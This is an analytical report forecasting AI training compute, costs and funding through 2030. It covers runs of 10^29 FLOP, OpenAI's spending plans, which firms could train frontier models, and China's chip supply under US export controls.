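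Chip production is growing within the range Epoch expected. Epoch assumed that the number of chips made would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. Together, these assumptions imply that the amount of compute added would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

Revenue has grown faster than the yearly tripling that Epoch extrapolated in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. In 2024, Epoch suggested that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, over $40 billion a year later, so the company as a whole probably earned more than $20 billion in that time.

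The cost of the largest sites is also rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, has a capital cost of $35 billion. If the cost of the largest site keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, it will pass $200 billion in early 2029.

But Epoch's 2024 assumption that a single run could use 26% of all AI chips, with a range of 16–40%, looks far too high. In 2025, Epoch estimated that frontier runs were using only about 2.5% of installed capacity, since most chips do other work. So there are more chips than Epoch expected, but each run uses a much smaller share of them.

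16 million H100e would be 2.5% of the world's compute if the world had 640 million. It had 20 million at the end of 2025. If the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the total will reach roughly 340 million at the end of 2028 and 850 million at the end of 2029. If growth is slower, a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030 would require a developer to use a larger share of the world's chips on one model than any developer does now.

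No single site planned so far would be enough for a run of 10^29 FLOP either. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, says Epoch expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then have 3.7 million H100e in early 2028. In six months at 40% utilisation, it could do about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, so a run of 10^29 would need more than four such sites working together, or one much larger site.

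### How much the growth rate matters

The next table starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025 and applies different growth rates:

| Yearly growth | Largest run at the start of 2030, FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | When runs reach 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3 × 10^28 | 62 | Spring 2031 |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^28 | 140 | Spring 2030 |
| 4-fold | 2.6 × 10^29 | 512 | Spring 2029 |
| 5-fold | 7 × 10^29 | 1,400 | Autumn 2028 |

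After four and a half years, training runs on the fastest growth path are more than 20 times as large as those on the slowest. But the date when runs reach 10^29 FLOP varies by only about two and a half years. Forecasts of when runs will reach a given size are therefore more robust than forecasts of how large they will be on a given date.

The starting point matters less. If a company had secretly trained a model twice as large as Grok 4 in mid-2025, every run in the table would double in size, but at 4-fold annual growth, any given size would be reached only six months earlier.

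The 5-fold rate is the trend for the largest language models since 2020. It will be hard to sustain because part of it came from lengthening training runs, which will probably stop around 2027. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to training time, and without that third, 5-fold growth becomes 2.9-fold. Epoch also estimates that runs get 1.4 times longer each year. Removing that increase instead leaves 3.6-fold growth.

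The world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than that as long as developers keep increasing their share of the world's chips, or the share of their own chips that they use for one run. Both shares could still rise a lot, so growth of 3- to 4-fold a year seems plausible for a few more years. For example, 4-fold annual growth until mid-2028 and 2.5-fold annual growth afterwards would give runs of 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030. For runs to grow 5-fold a year until 2030, developers would have to do almost everything faster than they currently plan to.

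### The cost of a 10^29 FLOP run

The number of chips follows from the formula for training FLOP. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, and six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds. At 40% utilisation:

10^29 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 16 million H100e

New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100e, including buildings and other equipment. The TPU systems and data centres that Anthropic is financing cost about $46,000 per H100e. At $50,000 each, 16 million H100e would cost $800 billion.

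A developer would buy this hardware closer to 2030, when it should be cheaper. Epoch estimates that chips do about 30% more work per dollar each year. Over four years, work per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3^4 ≈ 2.86, so the cost falls to about $17,500 per H100e, or $280 billion in total.

This is the capital cost, the price of everything the run needs. The chips are still useful afterwards. If they last five years, a six-month run uses up a tenth of their life, so the amortised cost is about $28 billion. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

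| Change | H100e needed, million | Capital cost, $ billion | Amortised cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 280 | 28 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 8 | 140 | 14 |
| 25% utilisation | 25 | 440 | 44 |
| Nine months instead of six | 11 | 190 | 28 |
| Price-performance improves 20% a year | 16 | 390 | 39 |
| Price-performance doesn't improve | 16 | 800 | 80 |

A longer run needs fewer chips but uses each for more of its life, so it lowers the capital cost without changing the amortised cost. This is one reason a developer short of capital might accept a nine-month run, even though a rival that starts later can use better methods.

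Electricity adds little to the cost. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, 16 million H100e will draw about 4.4 gigawatts in four years. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch gave for data centres in 2024, running them for six months would use about $1.7 billion of electricity. The amortised figure also leaves out interest and staff, but it somewhat overstates the cost of the buildings because they last much longer than five years.

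### What "training budget" should mean

The same run can reasonably be called a $28 billion or a $280 billion project, so it is important to say which cost a budget refers to.

For a company that owns its chips, the training budget should mean the amortised cost, since the company will use the chips for other things before and after the run. The capital cost matters for whether the company can do the run at all, because it has to raise the $280 billion before it can spend the $28 billion. An owner should also consider what else the chips could earn. If Google could rent them out for $40 billion over the same six months, using them to train a model costs it $40 billion in lost revenue, less whatever it saves by not serving customers.

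A renter pays for the months of the run. Sixteen million H100e for six months is about 70 billion H100e-hours, which would cost $119 billion at the $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid in late 2025. If rental prices fall as fast as the cost of the hardware, the same run will cost about $42 billion by 2030. This is more than the owner's $28 billion because the rent also covers electricity, interest and the cloud company's profit.

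But rental prices don't always follow hardware costs. They rose about 30% in early 2026 because compute was scarce. At the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the run would cost $315 billion.

Developers also usually can't rent this many chips for only six months. A five-year contract for 16 million H100e at about $0.60 an hour each would commit a developer to paying roughly $420 billion. This is the renter's equivalent of the capital cost, though the developer can pay it gradually, out of later revenue.

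All these figures cover only the final training run. At the three companies where the split is known, final runs took 10–23% of spending on research compute. If those shares hold, a developer that spends $28 billion on a final run will spend $120–290 billion on research compute in total. Developers might well devote a higher share to such a large run, because costs such as failed small-scale experiments don't have to grow in proportion.

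### OpenAI's spending plans

OpenAI's plans are the best public evidence of what a developer expects to spend by 2030, and they grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February, and a July presentation put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). An intermediate figure of $750 billion also came out in July (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*).

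These amounts cover all of OpenAI's compute over several years, including inference, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of one training run. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of $840 billion over the period. Compute alone would cost slightly more than that total. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* puts other expenses at $262 billion, which leaves $278 billion for investors and lenders to cover.

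The revenue forecast is less extreme than it looks. It requires growth of about 77% a year, considerably slower than in the year to August 2026, when OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled.

OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which leaves around $800 billion for 2027 through 2030, an average of $200 billion a year. If rental prices fall by the usual factor of 1.3 a year, they will be about $0.52 per H100e-hour in mid-2030, and $200 billion will rent 44 million H100e for a year. If spending instead grows at a steady rate from 2026, it will reach about $370 billion in 2030, enough to rent 80 million.

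A run on 16 million H100e would use 20–36% of such a fleet for half a year. This would not be unusual, since GPT-4.5 probably used about a third of OpenAI's chips for four months. So OpenAI's plan is large enough for a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 if chips keep getting cheaper. If rental prices stay at $1.70 per H100e-hour, $200 billion will rent only 13 million H100e for a year, too few for the run.

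OpenAI has not yet signed contracts for all of this. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimates that the contracts OpenAI has disclosed will cost $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The largest are with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and most last five to eight years. OpenAI pays as the capacity comes into use, so late or cancelled data centres would reduce the total. OpenAI can still drop the remaining $240 billion or so of the plan.

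### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), makes predictions that we can now compare with Epoch's estimates and OpenAI's figures. Dean modeled the leading company on OpenAI.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Actual or current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
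| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 53 million if growth continues |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million |
| Leading company's average compute in 2026 | 4 million H100e | About 3.3–3.7 million |
| Its compute costs in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Its compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion |
| Its revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | $36 billion (OpenAI's forecast) |
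| Largest run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

The forecasts of compute and spending have been very good. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, and it will exceed that if companies keep adding compute at the current rate. He expected the leading company to average 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027, while OpenAI's internal power forecast works out to about 21 million at the end of that year.

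The forecast for training runs has been much less accurate, at least on public evidence. Dean multiplied the world's compute by the leading company's share, then by the fraction of that company's compute used for training runs. For the run ending in early 2026, this gave 18 million × 9% × 40%, or about 650,000 H100e for seven or eight months. OpenAI had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but the 40% was far higher than the share that goes to final runs. In 2024, the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took about 7% of its compute.

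Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Dean's 40% also covers training that never led to a release. There may also have been larger runs whose compute was never published. Still, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas Dean predicted that the leading company's runs would grow 4-fold in about nine months. The error was in his estimates of how companies divide their compute, which he called a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

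Dean's estimates of the full cost of ownership per H100e are also lower than the costs above, at $25,000 in 2025, falling to $15,000 in 2027. New Carlisle cost twice his 2025 figure per H100e, perhaps because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest, so each H100e needs more building and power equipment. If Dean's figures are closer to what a typical buyer pays, a run of 10^29 FLOP would need roughly $140 billion of hardware at 2029 prices instead of $280 billion.

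### Slower growth

The most obvious way for scaling to slow is for capital expenditure to stop growing. If global spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, the world's stock of chips would still reach about 220 million H100e at the end of 2029. If the largest run continued to use 2.5% of that stock, it would have 5.5 million H100e and reach about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in six months, close to the figure in the 2.5-fold row of the growth table.

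If capex slowed, a run of 10^29 FLOP would still be possible, but it would take 7% of the world's compute. A developer with OpenAI's current share would have to use most of its compute, and few companies would stop serving customers for six months to train one model. A slowdown would therefore mainly delay runs of this size by a few years, rather than rule them out.

Investors might also stop paying if larger models no longer improved enough. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but Epoch found that it did about as well as its compute would predict. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and earlier models had gained about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. However, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get a better product. If that keeps happening, developers could have the money and chips for a 10^29 run and still choose to train a smaller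 model.

Growth in inference could have a similar effect. Epoch expects training and inference compute to grow together because a developer can substitute one for the other. In its example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, since a better-trained model needs less compute for each answer. That would cut the total from 101 units to 20, so a company that neglects training wastes compute.

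This is a good argument against training falling to a tiny share of compute, but the share could still change a lot, as it did when OpenAI shifted towards inference in 2025. If a company's total compute grows 3.5-fold a year but the final run's share of it halves over four years, the compute used for final runs grows only 2.9-fold a year.

A reinforcement learning run of 10^29 FLOP at 20% utilisation would need 32 million H100e, or about $560 billion of hardware. But a developer can spread reinforcement learning over many sites and keep adding to the same model for years. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, each new model adds 10^28 FLOP of training to the previous one. By 2030, it may be unclear where one training run ends and the next begins, and a model could accumulate 10^29 FLOP without any single run of that size.

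Safety problems can stop training, as they did for some of OpenAI's work in 2026, but short pauses have little effect on the long-term trend. If runs grow 4-fold a year, a two-week pause makes the largest run on a given date about 5% smaller, and a three-month pause makes it about 30% smaller. A full year's pause would reduce it to a quarter of the size, while a permanent fall in growth from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year would reduce it to an eighth by the start of 2030. Developers may also keep installing chips during a pause and resume with a larger cluster.

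Safety concerns could do more damage by making it harder to raise money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because of such concerns, CNA reports. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but expects to use it up by 2028, before most of its planned spending.

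## Which organisations could train frontier models in 2030

In 2030, perhaps three or four companies will be able to train frontier models, if the term means models from the largest training runs of the day, which get more expensive every year. The term can also mean models that reach a fixed level, such as 10^26 FLOP of training or the abilities of today's best models. Reaching a fixed level gets cheaper every year, and hundreds of organisations will probably be able to afford a run in 2030 that would have set a record in early 2025.

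### An upper bound for the largest runs

A training run of 10^29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100e for six months. A developer also needs chips to serve its users and test ideas for its next model. If it can spare 10–20% of its chips for the run, it needs a fleet of 80 to 160 million H100e.

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year for four years, it reaches:

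20 million × 2.5^4 ≈ 780 million H100e

A fleet of 80 to 160 million would be 10–20% of this total, so at most four to nine developers could have one. If the world's compute only doubles each year, the total would be 320 million and each fleet would be 25–50% of it, so at most two to four developers could have one.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Fleet needed, million H100e | Most developers that could qualify |
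|---|---|---|
| None | 80–160 | 4–9 |
| World compute grows 2-fold a year | 80–160 | 2–4 |
| Frontier developers get only half of the world's compute | 80–160 | 2–4 |
| A developer can spare a third of its fleet | 48 | 16 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 40–80 | 9–19 |
| The largest run is 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP | about 210–420 | 1–3 |

These numbers are all upper limits, because they assume that the qualifying developers have equal fleets and together hold all the chips (or half of them, in the third row). Real fleets differ a lot in size, so the true number should be lower.

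Slow growth in the world's compute reduces the number of developers only if the largest run stays at 10^29 FLOP, but the largest run would probably shrink too. The ceiling on the number of developers is the fraction of its fleet that a developer can spare, divided by the fraction of the world's compute that the run takes. The run takes about 2% (16 million out of 780 million). If frontier runs keep taking 2%, the ceiling stays at four to nine however fast the world builds chips.

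A separate projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives a similar number. In its median scenario, training all notable models takes about five times as much compute in total as the largest single run. That is enough for at most about five runs of the largest size, and fewer in practice because smaller models also use some of the compute.

Many more developers can get fairly close. Epoch AI also counts models that use more than 10% as much compute as the largest training run. Its median projection for 2030 is 11 such models, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. The number of developers could be smaller, because one company can release several of these models in a year.

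### The American candidates

The table below shows how much of each organisation's fleet a run on 16 million H100e would take at the start of 2030. The figures are based on the assumption that each organisation's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, so its share stays the same. The last column uses 2-fold growth instead.

| Organisation | End of 2025, million H100e | End of 2029, million H100e | Part of the fleet the run takes | The same with 2-fold growth |
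|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (owned) | 5.0 | 195 | 8% | 20% |
| Microsoft (owned) | 3.5 | 137 | 12% | 29% |
| Amazon (owned) | 2.5 | 98 | 16% | 40% |
| Meta (owned) | 2.25 | 88 | 18% | 44% |
| OpenAI (used) | 1.74 | 68 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind (used) | 1.58 | 62 | 26% | 63% |
| Anthropic (used) | 1.19 | 46 | 34% | 84% |
| Meta's lab (used) | 1.00 | 39 | 41% | 100% |
| SpaceXAI (used) | 0.62 | 24 | 67% | More than it has |

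Four owners could do the run with less than a fifth of their chips, but none of the five developers could with its current share. However, GPT-4.5 probably took about a third of OpenAI's chips for four months. If each developer used that fraction of its chips for that long, OpenAI and DeepMind would have enough and Anthropic would be borderline.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also increasing their shares. Dean forecast in 2025 that the two or three best-supplied developers would each use 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI seems to be on track for that, since its internal power forecast works out to about 21 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 16% of the roughly 135 million the world should have by then. A developer that kept a 15–20% share until the end of 2029 would have 117 to 156 million H100e, and the run would use only 10–14% of them.

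Google is the company most likely to be able to train frontier models in 2030. It has the chips, a leading lab and a profitable business that can pay for both, and no other company has all three to the same degree. However, it can't use all its chips freely, because cloud customers have contracts for many of them and its advertising business needs a lot of the rest. Many of the five-year contracts that customers signed in 2025 will have run out by 2030, so Google will have more freedom to give DeepMind a large block of chips.

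OpenAI has the customers and the research staff, but it has to raise most of the money. Its planned spending would rent 44–80 million H100e in 2030 if prices keep falling. If OpenAI managed only half of that, a training run of 10^29 FLOP would take 40–73% of its chips, and it would have to turn away users.

Anthropic's position depends even more on continued growth. Epoch AI notes that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 80-fold a year, which is almost certainly unsustainable. Its compute spending was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If that doubles every year, it will reach $320 billion in late 2029, enough to rent about 61 million H100e at $0.60 an hour each. The run would then take 26% of its fleet. If spending grows only 50% a year, Anthropic could rent about 26 million H100e, and the run would take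 over 60% of them.

Meta should have enough chips, since the run would take 18% of what it is on track to own. Whether its lab gets them depends on the company's priorities. Epoch AI reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta is weaker on sales. Dean expected its share of the world's compute to slip from 12% to 9% by the end of 2027, because its mostly open models would earn too little to justify building as fast as its rivals. Advertising revenue could still pay for one very large run, but it is less clear that shareholders would accept one every year without customers for the models.

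SpaceXAI would need two-thirds of its projected fleet to train a frontier model in 2030. It trained the largest known model in 2025, so it has been willing to use a lot of its compute for one run. But it now rents many of its chips to Anthropic and Google, which suggests that it doesn't intend to do the largest run of 2030. It is still a candidate, because it could take the chips back when the contracts end and SpaceX can build large sites quickly.

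Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have the chips and the cash, but their labs seem to be well behind Google's and Meta's. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of the two labs, which could already have a lot of compute. Either company could pay for a training run of 10^29 FLOP. To do it well, they would need earlier experiments and experienced staff, and they would have to use chips that their cloud customers currently rent.

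### Owners and tenants

The owners and developers in the table can't all train at once, because many of the chips appear twice. Microsoft's 137 million H100e include chips that OpenAI would rent, and Amazon's 98 million include chips for Anthropic. If Amazon trained its own frontier model on the chips at New Carlisle, Anthropic couldn't use them for Claude.

The organisations likely to train frontier models are therefore those that use the compute, though its owners could refuse to host a run. Colossus 1 is an extreme example because it adds to Anthropic's ability to train models even though a competitor owns all of it.

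Ownership is also becoming less clear. Epoch AI points out that outside investors will own part of Meta's Hyperion data centre, as they already do with some of xAI's. Some tenants may become owners. Dean expected the leading developer to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Anthropic's purchases of TPUs are a step towards owning its compute.

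Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely to train models at the largest scale in 2030, with Meta a plausible fourth. If funding runs short before then, Google is the least likely to drop out, and Microsoft or Amazon could take over the role of a lab that rents its computing power.

### How much compute China has

Chinese developers make some of the best models outside the five leading American labs, but they have far less compute. Estimates of how much they have differ mainly in what they include. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

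The broadest estimate comes from the newsletter ChinaTalk and also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

| Source of the chips | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
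| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's 20 million. A second ChinaTalk article independently reached nearly the same figure by estimating what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. That is reassuring, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. For example, the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100e through 2025, which would be about a third of China's total.

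Even 2.8 million H100e isn't much for one country's whole industry, since OpenAI alone used 1.74 million. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others have to share China's chips, and some of those chips do other work, as some of Google's do.

Chinese developers may also find it harder to add to the chips they rent abroad. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, the United States began on 31 May 2026 to require licences for chip sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is located. Wing describes the rule as covering new purchases, so a Chinese developer might still rent from a foreign cloud company. ChinaTalk describes the controls on such remote access as weak to nonexistent, but it doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data so far. That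 seems too pessimistic, since a run inside one data centre in Malaysia hardly depends on the distance to Beijing.

### Huawei and the export controls

China could avoid the controls by making enough chips itself, but Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, is far from doing so. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would total 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia released four years earlier.

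Export controls limit Huawei partly by preventing China from buying the most advanced lithography machines. As a result, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold advantage in density to last through 2030.

Memory is currently the tighter limit. China makes little high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei is using up a stockpile from Samsung. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead, which makes them better suited to processing a user's request than to generating the answer.

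Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's growing lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory offsets much of the gain. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as China can produce for Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in speed per gigabyte grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two advantages gives a gap of about 100 times, so with only Chinese memory Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it, it would reach about 11%.

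On these figures, a single run of 10^29 FLOP would take almost every AI chip that Huawei makes from 2026 to 2029. Suppose Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year from 23 million H100e in 2026. If Huawei made 1% as much as Nvidia in 2027 and 2028, it would produce about 0.6 million H100e and then 1.4 million. If it recovered to 4% in 2029, it would make about 14 million, bringing its total for the four years to around 17 million.

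The sites are also small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The site uses 170 megawatts, which gives about 480 H100e per megawatt, half as many as in OpenAI's fleet. It cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. At 40% utilisation, which is probably too high for Huawei's software, the site could match Grok 4's training run in about six months.

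The controls could also change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same 8-bit speed as the H100. Selling three million H200s to China in 2026 would add 3 million H100e, slightly more than the compute that ChinaTalk thinks China can use now. The Council calculates that China couldn't make that much itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A sale on this scale would make Chinese developers much stronger in 2027, but the chips would provide less than a fifth of the compute needed for one of the largest runs in 2030.

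Money is also a problem for China's six leading AI companies, which together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Some have rich parent companies or backers, whose combined market value Wing puts at over $1.5 trillion. Investors have also been enthusiastic at times. One listed Chinese developer, with $106 million in revenue the year before, was briefly worth over $127 billion, Fortune (2026) reports. Its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Even at its peak, the company was worth less than half as much as the $280 billion of hardware that a 10^29 FLOP training run would probably need.

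Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, claims it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors, Fortune reports. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that the chips were used for some of the training. But Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei's statement didn't specify whether this was pre-training or a later stage that takes less compute. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

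No Chinese company is therefore likely to do one of the largest runs in 2030 on its own, though a national project has a better chance. Dean expected China to keep about 12% of the world's compute and combine it in one project. If China kept a 10% share, it would have 78 million H100e at the end of 2029, and such a run would use a fifth of them. But with Huawei's output this low, China could only keep that share by importing or renting tens of millions of H100e.

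### Governments

Other governments would find it hard to build a suitable computer themselves, even if they could afford one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, if a government approved a machine as expensive as the leading one and took three years to build it, the leading machine would by then cost about 7 times as much (1.9^3). A public programme would need a budget that grows every year, and it would have to compete for chips and memory with companies that order years ahead.

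A government can get compute faster by using companies' chips, renting them or, in an emergency, ordering their owners to make them available. The United States could do this most easily, since 72% of the compute is there. A smaller public computer can still be very useful to universities and could train plenty of models at a fixed level of compute.

### How many models will pass fixed thresholds

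By 2030, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a thousandth the size of a 10^29 run, should need about 16,000 H100e for six months, with a capital cost of around $280 million and an amortised cost of $28 million. Many companies, universities and governments could pay that. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the amortised cost would be about $3 million.

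Epoch AI projected in 2025 how many models will pass such thresholds. Its three scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many models they publish and how many of those come close to the largest run:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 | 2029 |
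| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 | 2027 |

The median scenario also has over 100 models above 10^27 FLOP by 2030. To get these numbers, Epoch extrapolated the growth of the largest training run, estimated how many notable models developers would publish each year, and distributed those models across levels of training compute in the same pattern as since 2010. The count changed by up to a factor of two depending on which past year Epoch used for the pattern.

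The projection covers only notable models, meaning those that set a record, have many users or citations, or are similarly important. It also counts a base model and any versions developers make by training it further as one model. Far below the frontier, the number of published models could be four times as high as projected. But the median scenario implies about 50 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, around half of what Epoch then expected all AI to use. That may leave less power for inference than developers want, so the median could be too high for the largest models.

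A fixed amount of compute also buys a better model each year. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. If chips also do 1.35 times as much work per dollar each year, a model that costs $100 million to train in 2026 would cost this much in 2030:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Fall in cost per year | Cost in 2030 |
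|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | $2.9 million |
| 3-fold | 4.05-fold | $370,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 7.2-fold | $38,000 |

The slow and fast cases differ by a factor of 75, so these figures are only a rough guide. They also cover only the final training run. A newcomer still has to pay staff, get data and run many experiments, although it can skip some experiments if others have published the results. But in all three cases, training a model as good as those of 2026 should be within reach of a medium-sized company by 2030.

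### How far behind the followers are

Developers outside the leading labs are catching up with each new frontier model quite quickly. *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, cites an Epoch AI comparison in which Chinese models were about 7 months behind the leading American ones. Fortune reported in July that Meituan's model performed as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February, a lag of about 5 months. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is 6–7 months behind the frontier.

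These lags are shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much on research compute in 2024 as two Chinese developers did. If the largest runs grow 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year. A developer with a 25th of the leader's compute would be ln(25) ÷ ln(12) ≈ 1.3 years behind, or almost 16 months, which is more than twice the lag that Epoch finds.

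Part of the explanation is that followers can read what the leaders publish, hire people who worked for them, and avoid ideas that are known to have failed. They can also train on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. A small model that learns from a stronger model's worked solutions doesn't have to discover them through its own expensive trial and error.

The comparison may also make followers look better than they are. A developer can focus on the abilities that benchmarks measure and be further behind on everything else. The 25-fold gap is in all research compute, and the gap in final training runs may be smaller.

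Followers that rely on copying can keep pace only while they can learn from the leaders' work. Epoch AI notes that leading developers have been publishing less about how they train their models. They could also limit outsiders' view of their models' reasoning, or keep their best models for internal use. If copying stopped completely, the lag might grow towards the 16 months that compute alone implies. It probably won't stop completely, because companies have to let customers use their models to earn money from them, and researchers change jobs.

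The gap could grow much larger if AI systems take over AI research. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, AI systems do most of the research, and the leading developer uses 35% of its compute for experiments and another 20% to generate training data. Better methods would then come mainly from having more compute, and fewer people would know them. The followers' short lag so far is good evidence of how closely they can follow when human researchers share ideas, but little evidence of how closely they could follow if most ideas came from models inside a single company.

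Followers also have to stay in business. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times the number at the start of 2024, according to official figures that BOFIT quotes. But BOFIT describes the industry's profits as weak, because companies that give their models away are mostly counting on future revenue. If investors lose patience, there could be fewer developers of open models in 2030 even though training such models will be cheap.

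### Training on scattered machines

In principle, many small owners could pool their chips over the internet and train a large model without a big data centre. The obstacle is slow communication between machines. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, and sending that once over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes 44 hours. A machine that does a hundred 10-second training steps between exchanges would compute for 17 minutes and then wait almost two days.

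The machines also need enough memory to hold the model. Even Nvidia's B300, with 288 gigabytes of memory, can store only about a seventh of those 2 terabytes, and training takes several times more memory than storing the model. So volunteers with gaming computers can't train a model of this size in the usual way, though they could help train a much smaller one.

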